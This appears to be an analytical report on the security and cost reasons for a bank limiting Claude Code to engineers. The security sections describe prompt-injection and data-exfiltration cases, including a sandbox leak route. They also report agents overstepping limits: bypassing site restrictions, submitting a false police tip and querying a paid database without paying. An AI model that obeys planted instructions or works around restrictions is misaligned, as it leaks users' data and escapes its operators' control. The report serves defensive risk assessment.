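A language model receives the trader's request, the files the agent opens and the web pages it reads as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably tell which words came from the trader. If a file or web page contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may carry it out. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for this.

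Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argued that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an outsider could have written
- a way to send information out

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads outside text that can carry the attacker's instructions, and has an outside connection to send the data through. Removing any one of these prevents the theft.

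Willison had collected dozens of examples by then, in products from companies including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But they can't fix a combination that users put together from separate tools. A trader might connect an agent to email one week and to the trade files the next, and neither step would look dangerous.

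A trading desk might have an agent that reads client emails and market news every morning and compares them with the desk's private positions. Outsiders write the emails and the news. Clients are unlikely to attack their own bank, but someone may have broken into a client's mailbox, and anyone can publish a web page. The agent therefore handles both untrusted text and private data. If it can also send email or open web addresses, one planted message could cause it to send out client orders while the trader sees only the usual summary. Willison noted in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) that Anthropic itself has warned about instructions hidden in websites, emails and documents.

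The morning list of heavy sellers is much safer. It uses the bank's own trade files, so it involves private data but almost no outside text, except perhaps a comment field with a client's words in it. It also needs no outside connection, so the bank could let an agent build and run it with the network switched off.

For the email job, the bank could use two agents. One would summarize the emails and news without access to positions, and the other would work on the positions using the summary, without seeing the originals. This would reduce the danger but not remove it, because the summary could pass on a planted instruction. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an account of the company's own defenses and their failures, warns against trusting such summaries more than other text from tools.

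### How often planted instructions work

The best models no longer have the "very good chance" of obeying an instruction planted in a web page that Willison described in 2025. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt each one to the last result, they succeeded in about 5% to 6% of cases. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may do better.

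The higher figure matters more for a desk that receives email all day, because an outsider can keep rewording a message. At 5.5%, about 1 attack in 18 succeeds. Willison distrusts products advertised as stopping 95% of attacks for a similar reason, and calls 95% a failing grade in web security.

A test on Anthropic's own staff in February 2026 had a much worse result. A researcher there tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with instructions that looked like routine work but included a harmful step. The researcher then repeated the instructions 25 times, and Claude sent login details to an outside address 24 times.

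The result differs from 0.1% because these instructions came from the user, whom Claude is supposed to obey. The model's defenses look for text that conflicts with what the user wants, and here there was no conflict. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files the agent could open and where it could send data would have worked.

Anthropic doesn't say what the employee's job was. An engineer who read the instructions closely might have noticed the harmful step, though most traders probably wouldn't have. But the employee was fooled despite working for the company that makes Claude Code, so familiarity with AI doesn't protect much against a request that appears to come from a colleague.

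### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can also cause trouble without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), most were what Anthropic calls "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

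The tip in that headline came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It told a Philadelphia police website that it might have information about an unsolved homicide. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it. In another test, the same model was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

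Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It is changing Claude's training and has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Most of the cases happened in tests, but one came from a company researcher's own use, when Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. The researcher presumably knew far more about AI models than the average trader or engineer.

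At a bank, persistence might look harmless. Suppose yesterday's trade file is missing when the agent prepares a trader's morning list. The trader would want to know the file was missing. A persistent agent might instead use a copy from a colleague's folder, which the trader can open but has no business reason to read. The list would appear on time, and the trader might never learn where the data came from.

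*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. At a large bank, that could still mean many workarounds. If each of Goldman's 12,000 engineers made 10 requests a day, and each request took 30 responses, there would be 3.6 million responses and up to 360 workarounds a day. The true number could be far lower, and most workarounds would probably be trivial. Barring traders reduces the total but leaves most of the problem in place.

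Test results like these may not match everyday use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six models in the study behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results a lot, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. A bank that relies on published tests could therefore overestimate how often an agent will misbehave, and would do better to monitor its own agents on its own work.

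### What the 56% figure measures

The Israeli newspaper Globes wrote that the restriction was unsurprising because AI-written code is full of security holes. It cited a Veracode finding that such code passed security tests only 56% of the time. Veracode sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws, so it benefits when companies worry about them.

The number comes from Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), a July press release. Veracode had AI models write code and checked whether it contained a weakness that an attacker could use. The latest round covered 11 new models and 80 tasks, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 68%, and six of the models scored between 50% and 53%. Pass rates also varied by programming language, from 63% for Python to 30% for Java.

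Veracode describes 56% as the average across more than 100 models since its program began, almost unchanged from last year. But the same release gives averages of 53% for large models and 51% for both medium and small ones. An average over those models must be between 51% and 53%, so the 56% must cover a different set. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, but the figure is better read as "a bit over half".

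A more important limitation is that Veracode gave the models no instructions about security and tested them without an agent's tools or any human review. A coding agent can run a security scanner on its own work and fix the problems it finds. At Goldman, an engineer's code also goes through the deployment pipeline's security checks. A bank therefore can't use the figure to estimate what share of programs made with Claude Code would be unsafe in use. The figure does suggest that people who don't ask for secure code often won't get it, and a trader is less likely than an engineer to ask.

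A security flaw is also less serious in some programs than in others. A flaw in a website that takes input from the public can let an attacker in. The morning list runs on one computer and reads the bank's own files, so an attacker would struggle to reach it. The danger grows if colleagues turn the list into a shared service.

*FlowCheck* tested whether AI-built web applications did what the researchers had asked, not whether they were secure, so the failures it found neither confirm nor contradict Veracode's figure. An independent security test of complete coding agents, with their usual tools switched on, would be much more useful to a bank than either.

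Security tests also don't catch wrong numbers. A scanner would pass the morning list even if the list counted cancelled orders as sales, because an attacker gains nothing from that mistake. Veracode found that nearly all the code written by the models it tested followed the rules of the programming language, so a faulty program will usually still start. There seems to be no good public figure for how often coding agents get financial calculations wrong, although these errors are the harm most likely to affect a trader's daily work.

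Veracode's co-founder, Chris Wysopal, doesn't think restricting access is the answer. He advised treating AI-written code like any other unreviewed code, by scanning and fixing it before use. He was defending the release of advanced models to developers and security staff, though, and did not mention traders.

### The theft from Binance

The largest recent theft involving an internal AI tool began with attacks on engineers. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI later blamed North Korea. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) quotes the company's incident report. In June, an engineer looking for a popular AI coding tool installed tampered software, which let the attackers learn who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. In September,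 they lured another engineer into a fake job interview and got malicious code onto that engineer's work computer. On 20 October, they used it and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers.

Binance didn't say what the AI tool was or how the attackers used it, according to Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* (the figure is apparently in Australian dollars). The case is therefore weak evidence about coding agents in particular. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that the company has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials.

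A rule like Goldman's would not have prevented this, because every employee whose computer the attackers are known to have compromised was an engineer. One of them had permission to deploy new software, which the attackers used. Engineers may be harder to fool than traders, but this kind of access makes them more valuable targets.

No public source links either the Binance theft or Anthropic's October report to Goldman's decision. Bloomberg's story, as carried by NDTV, mentions neither. The theft is a particularly unlikely cause because it happened two days before the end of the month in which Goldman updated its guidance, and the bank had already carried out a review. Anthropic's report came early enough to have influenced the decision, but the timing doesn't show that it did.

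### What each control can do

A bank can reduce these risks in five main ways: by restricting the agent's data, isolating the agent, having the user approve its actions, logging what it does, or limiting who may use it.

Restricting data means giving the agent only what the job requires. For the morning list, the bank could provide a read-only copy of one month's trade files with codes in place of client names. The trader would match the codes to names afterwards, outside the agent. A leak would reveal much less, and the agent couldn't damage the original records. BNY's approved datasets work on a similar principle. But somebody has to prepare the data, and a trader with a new idea may need a file nobody has prepared.

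Isolated execution means running the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits which files the agent can open and which outside addresses it can reach. This works whether the problem starts with a careless user, the model or an attacker. When Claude writes code in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, the code runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has chosen.

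Even so, data got out of Cowork through an Anthropic address that the sandbox allowed because Cowork needs it. An outside researcher or company reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude send other files from the same folder through that address to a stranger's account. Anthropic fixed the problem by also checking whose account a request uses. A bank that builds its own sandbox could easily make the same mistake, and Anthropic says that its custom parts have failed more often than the standard ones.

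Isolation also hides the agent from the security software that companies run on employees' computers. With Cowork, administrators can collect event records afterwards, but Anthropic admits this isn't the same as live monitoring. That is a drawback for a bank, which has to supervise its staff.

Finance chiefs seem to like having a person approve each action an AI agent takes. In a PYMNTS survey, 43% of chief financial officers at firms using or testing agents would give them moderate access to systems if a person approved their actions, and none would give them full access. This safeguard may be weaker than it sounds. Anthropic's data from Claude Code shows that users approved about 93% of requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention the more requests they saw.

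Adding a sandbox to Claude Code reduced the number of permission requests by 84%. A user who used to see 50 a day would see 8, and might actually read them. Claude Code's automatic setting stops about 83% of actions that go further than the user wanted, and blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands. Because the rest of the unwanted actions get through, Anthropic recommends using the setting inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

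Logging mostly helps after the event. It can show which agent opened a file and who was using the agent, which a bank needs to know for supervision. But if planted text has caused an agent to send data out, the log may contain only an ordinary, permitted request. Logs also help only if somebody reads them. Anthropic discovered the false Philadelphia tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it.

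Live monitoring is better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors models during tests. If a model tries aggressively to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A bank could use a similar program to catch attempts to open deal files or send client data outside the bank.

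Limiting who can use Claude Code is the easiest control to apply. It reduces the number of agents that can go wrong but doesn't make the remaining agents any safer.

The ratings in this table are rough judgments, since banks have published no tests that compare the controls.

| Control | Data leaving the bank | Outsider steering the agent | Agent exceeding its instructions | Wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
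| Restricted data | Strong | Limits what the outsider can get | Limits the damage | Helps if the bank cleans the data first |
| Isolated execution | Strong, if permitted addresses are safe | Limits what the outsider can get | Strong | No help |
| Approval of each action | Weak when requests are frequent | Weak | Fair, if the user understands the commands | No help |
| Logging | Mostly after the event | Mostly after the event | Live blocking can stop some actions | Helps trace the mistake |
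| Limits on users | Fewer agents that could leak | Fewer targets | Fewer agents, with users likelier to notice | Fewer unchecked scripts |

### Which harms depend on the user's training

Anthropic gives Goldman's rule some support. It says asking the user for approval is workable in Claude Code only because the average user is a developer, who can read the commands and judge the risk. It doesn't expect most office workers to do that. A trader using Claude Code in its manual setting would have to approve commands without knowing what they do, so the approval step would provide little control.

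But Anthropic responded to this problem by building a more isolated product for office workers. It advises matching the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent. Goldman could follow this advice by giving traders an agent that can't reach anything sensitive, no matter how they answer its questions. It is not public whether the bank considered this.

Training helps most when an agent exceeds its instructions. An engineer watching the agent may notice it has opened the wrong folder and stop it. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted it more often while it worked. Supervising this way is sensible, but it gets harder when one person runs several agents or the commands get more complicated.

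Training helps only partly against leaks. Engineers are more likely than bankers to recognize a command that uploads a file, but less likely to know that the file concerns a secret merger. A bank can't rely on either group to catch every mistake, so it still needs information barriers that apply to the agent's output.

Limiting Claude Code to engineers makes very little difference to prompt injection, because the planted text acts on the model and the user may never see it. Engineers may even be more exposed, since they often work with code from outside the bank. Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let hidden code run before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted a folder, so even an expert had no chance to refuse. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who downloads a colleague's or stranger's code to review it. It has since fixed the flaws.

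Avoiding wrong numbers depends more on what a person knows than on how much technical training they have, since an engineer may not know what a client really sold. The rule would mean fewer scripts that nobody else has checked. But traders who go back to building spreadsheets by hand can still make mistakes like JPMorgan's in 2012.

Goldman's rule should reduce unsupervised scripts and badly judged approvals, but it does much less about threats from outsiders. The bank still needs isolation and restricted data for its 12,000 engineers, whose agents can probably reach more important systems than a trader's could. If it already has these controls, extending them to some traders would be a fairly small step; otherwise, the larger risk remains even with traders barred.

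## What the tools cost and whether cost played a part

Goldman has never named cost as a reason for the rule, though its spokesperson's statement did not rule it out. Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV, mentions cost only as a worry for banks in general, which are spending millions of dollars on AI tools. Readers could easily infer that Goldman shared this worry, and t3n (2026), a German technology magazine, treated the rule as a sign of how Wall Street's AI boom is going.

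Cost is a plausible factor in Goldman's decision, because by the autumn of 2026 several large companies were rationing coding agents to save money. Whether it mattered at Goldman depends on what the tools cost and what a bank would do if they cost too much.

### How Anthropic charges for Claude Code

Businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan pay a seat fee for each person, plus a charge for every token (a unit of text, roughly a short word) that the model reads or writes. According to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*, the seat fee gives access to Claude, including Claude Code, but covers no usage. Morph, a software vendor, puts the seat fee at $20 per person per month.

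Tokens that the model writes cost five times as much as tokens it reads. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains that the model writes one token at a time, so a 200-token answer takes 200 runs of the model and occupies the hardware for longer. These were the list prices in October 2026, from Anthropic's *Pricing*:

| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written |
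|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 |

Large customers can negotiate discounts, and Goldman's contract is not public.

An agent uses far more tokens than a chat assistant because it works in steps, and Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. If a trader asks a chat assistant a 500-token question and gets a 500-token answer, the exchange costs 1.2 cents with Opus 5.5, Anthropic's recommended default for Claude Code.

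Now suppose the trader asks Claude Code to build the morning list of heavy sellers, and the agent takes 20 steps. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and descriptions of its tools. Each step adds 2,000 more, such as part of a trade file or an error message. The model reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 12,000 at the second and 48,000 at the twentieth, which adds up to 580,000. If it writes 500 tokens at each step, the bill is:

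- Reading: 580,000 × $4 ÷ 1,000,000 = $2.32
- Writing: 10,000 × $20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.20
- Total: $2.52, or 210 times the price of the chat question

Caching makes this much cheaper. Anthropic can store text the model has already processed. With Opus 5.5, it adds a 25% surcharge for storing the text, then charges a twentieth of the normal price to read it again. If all the repeated text comes from the cache, the list costs about 55 cents, still some 45 times the price of the chat question.

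The step and token counts are invented, but they show that one small tool is cheap to build. Running the finished script every morning uses no tokens. If the trader instead has the agent redo the whole job each day, the cost rises from 55 cents to about $130 over 240 working days.

Actual bills are larger because people use the agent all day. Anthropic reports that its business customers spend an average of $13 per developer for each day of use and $150 to $250 per developer a month, with 90% of users below $30 a day. Traders probably use it less often than developers do. But Anthropic warns that vague requests make the agent read more files than it needs, and people new to software may make such requests more often.

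GitHub also began billing by tokens in 2026, after changing its pricing in April, according to ITPro. If Bloomberg's "GitHub" means Copilot, both products that Goldman restricted cost more as people use them more. The change came at about the time traders and bankers seem to have got access.

### Argenti's view of token bills

In March 2026, Argenti expected token bills to become a problem but did not want staff to worry about them. He recalled in *Goldman CIO Marco Argenti on the Warp-Speed Improvements in AI* that he had predicted "token sticker shock" that year for finance chiefs, who would get unexpected bills. He thought token use would rise faster than token prices fell, making total spending a major cost for any organization, one to compare with the cost of people rather than of computers.

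Argenti responded by controlling the cost centrally. Goldman's AI platform has a model gateway, a program that receives each request and tries to send it to the cheapest model that will do the job equally well. Argenti's example was a question about the weather, which a small model on the bank's own machines can answer for very little. He said this work takes up much of the central AI team's time.

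He wanted to spare staff what he called "token anxiety". He compared it to driving an electric car with an 80-mile range, where the driver keeps planning routes and decides against going out for ice cream. He said staff should first find the best uses of AI and leave the savings to his team. He added "at least right now", which left room for limits later.

It is unclear whether the traders' use of Claude Code went through the gateway. If it did, Goldman could have sent their simpler jobs to Haiku, which costs a quarter as much as Opus, without taking the tool away.

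### Argenti's rule for when AI pays

Argenti also gave a rule of thumb that AI pays for itself as long as its tokens cost less per hour than the person using it. The rule leaves out the value of what the person makes. If a trader paid $100 an hour spends an hour and $5 of tokens building a tool that nobody opens, the bank loses $105 even though the tokens cost less than the trader.

A better test asks how much extra work the tokens buy. Write *w* for the hourly wage, *c* for the hourly cost of tokens and *g* for the extra work that a person gets done with AI, as a share of what they would have done without it. If an hour's work is worth an hour's wage, the tokens pay for themselves when:

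*c* < *g* × *w*

This matches Argenti's rule only when *g* is 1, meaning AI doubles a person's output. If AI raises output by 20%, someone paid $100 an hour should spend at most $20 an hour on tokens.

Anthropic's average of $13 a day is about $1.60 an hour over an eight-hour day. At a wage of $100 an hour, an agent covers that cost if it adds 1.6% to a person's output, or about eight minutes of work a day. But if the agent slows people down, as it did the developers in METR's first trial, it isn't worth using even if the tokens are free. Requiring tokens to cost less per hour than the person's wage can also be too strict. An agent that uses $150 of tokens in an hour would fail that test even if it finished two days of work in that time.

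Argenti offered the rule in passing on a podcast, and it works as a reason not to worry about small bills. It doesn't help decide whether traders should have Claude Code, because nearly all ordinary use passes it. Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* suggests measuring the cost of each outcome instead, and asking what the work would have cost without AI or whether anyone would have done it.

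People's time also costs much more than tokens. In the earlier break-even example, a trader and an engineer together spent 40 hours on the morning list in its first year. At $100 an hour, their time cost $4,000, while having Claude write the script cost a few dollars. If Goldman found traders' tools expensive, it was more likely because of engineers' hours than Anthropic's fees, and a spokesperson could naturally describe that expense as a matter of productivity.

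### How large the bill could have been

Goldman has about 35,000 staff outside engineering. If every one of them used $100 of Claude Code a month, the bank would pay:

35,000 × $100 × 12 = $42 million a year

The tools would cost $42 million a year, or 0.84% of Goldman's technology budget if that budget is $5 billion, which is a rough guess. That is $1,200 per person per year, which would be covered if each person saved one hour a month, at a wage of $100 an hour.

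The $100 is an assumption, and the total changes a lot with it:

| Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 3,500 people (one in ten) at $100 a month | $4.2 million |
| 35,000 people with a $20 seat who never use it | $8.4 million |
| 35,000 people at $100 a month | $42 million |
| 35,000 people at $200, the middle of Anthropic's range for developers | $84 million |
| 35,000 people at $1,500, Uber's monthly limit for one tool | $630 million |

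The row for 3,500 people is probably closest to what Goldman saved, since many of the 35,000 may never have had Claude Code and some of those who did would have used it only occasionally. The last row is nearly impossible because few people reach such a limit.

The 12,000 engineers who kept the tool would cost $28.8 million a year at the same $200 a month each. Opening Claude Code to everyone could have more than doubled the bill, an increase a finance department would notice even if the bank could easily afford it. But the amount traders and bankers spent is not public.

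### How other companies limited spending

Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget by April, so it capped spending on AI coding tools but kept them open to all employees. Lung (2026), in *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*, reported that employees may now spend up to $1,500 a month on each coding agent, so what they spend on Claude Code doesn't reduce what they can spend on Cursor, a rival product. Employees can see their own spending and ask for a higher limit. Uber's spokesperson confirmed the cap, which makes this one of the best-documented cases.

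Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, admitted that it was hard to link growing AI use to more useful features for customers. But Mills (2026) reports in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* that by late August Uber had reduced its AI costs while use kept growing, so a company evidently can save money without restricting who uses the tools.

Accenture, the consulting company, set a far lower figure. Since 1 October it has paid centrally for $29 of Claude per month for most of its staff, some of whom had been using more than $1,000 a month. Staff can exceed $29 if a project or team agrees to pay, according to Mint's *Accenture sets ₹2,700 per employee monthly limit on Claude AI usage*. In its memo, Accenture also told staff that it may reassess access based on "role requirements" and other factors, according to TechRadar's *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29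 on Claude* (2026). Both articles rely on a report by the technology site 404 Media.

Apple sets its limits partly by job. Citing unnamed people, Gurman reported in *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* that the company cut the daily allowance for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October. Many groups outside engineering have $100 a day, and Apple has considered reducing that to $25 for some. Over 21 working days, $100 a day is $2,100 a month, so even this lower allowance is generous compared with Accenture's. Some employees told Gurman that few engineers had been using the full $300. If so, the cut may save little.

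In May, Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft was cancelling Claude Code licenses its engineers had come to rely on, because so many people were using the tool. Microsoft sells a competing product, so cost may not have been its only reason.

ITPro lists Walmart among the companies that limited how much staff could use an internal AI tool, but less is known about its case. Among banks, JPMorgan said in July that it wanted employees to learn which model suits which task, so that nobody uses the most expensive one to summarize an analyst's report. Goldman's gateway does something similar, except that at JPMorgan the employees choose the model. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* names Citi as one of the companies its sources and leaked documents came from.

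### A spending cap compared with a limit by role

Spending caps and role limits save money in different ways. Suppose that out of ten traders, nine each use $20 of Claude Code a month and one uses $500. A monthly cap of $100 per person would save $400 and affect only the heaviest user. Taking the tool from all ten would save the whole $680, but nine of them each cost the bank less than a dollar per working day.

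If Goldman's main worry had been cost, the obvious response would have been a spending cap, which Anthropic's software lets a company set for each person or group. No public report mentions a cap for traders and bankers. The rule also lets engineers keep using the tool, though they are probably its heaviest users. Goldman may limit their spending in ways nobody has reported.

A role limit suits a worry about risk better than a spending cap does. A cap wouldn't prevent a faulty morning list, since the trader can make one for 55 cents, or stop an agent from opening the wrong folder.

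Companies use role limits to control spending. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide*, which covers keeping token use within budget, advises grouping staff by job. In its example, only the "Engineering" group can use Claude Code, which is almost exactly Goldman's rule. The guide warns that giving everyone access on day one is the fastest way to run up unexpected use. It also allows for exceptions, such as a product manager without technical training who needs Claude Code for one project.

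Some evidence suggests that companies also see low-value use by non-technical staff as a cost problem. According to leaked audio obtained by 404 Media, Accenture was looking for ways to stop such workers from using up companies' token budgets on trivial tasks like turning PDFs into slides. Goldman's traders used the coding tools partly for written and graphic content. If the bank's review found a lot of this, it could have concluded that an agent was too expensive for such work and that the GS AI Assistant would be enough.

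Limiting access by role is therefore weak evidence against cost as the main reason, though cost may have been a lesser one. Cost is also unlikely to be the main reason because, at $100 a month, a trader's tokens cost so little compared with the trader's pay that a bank convinced of even a small gain would have kept paying. Cost would matter more if Goldman had found no clear gain, because even a small expense would then be hard to justify.
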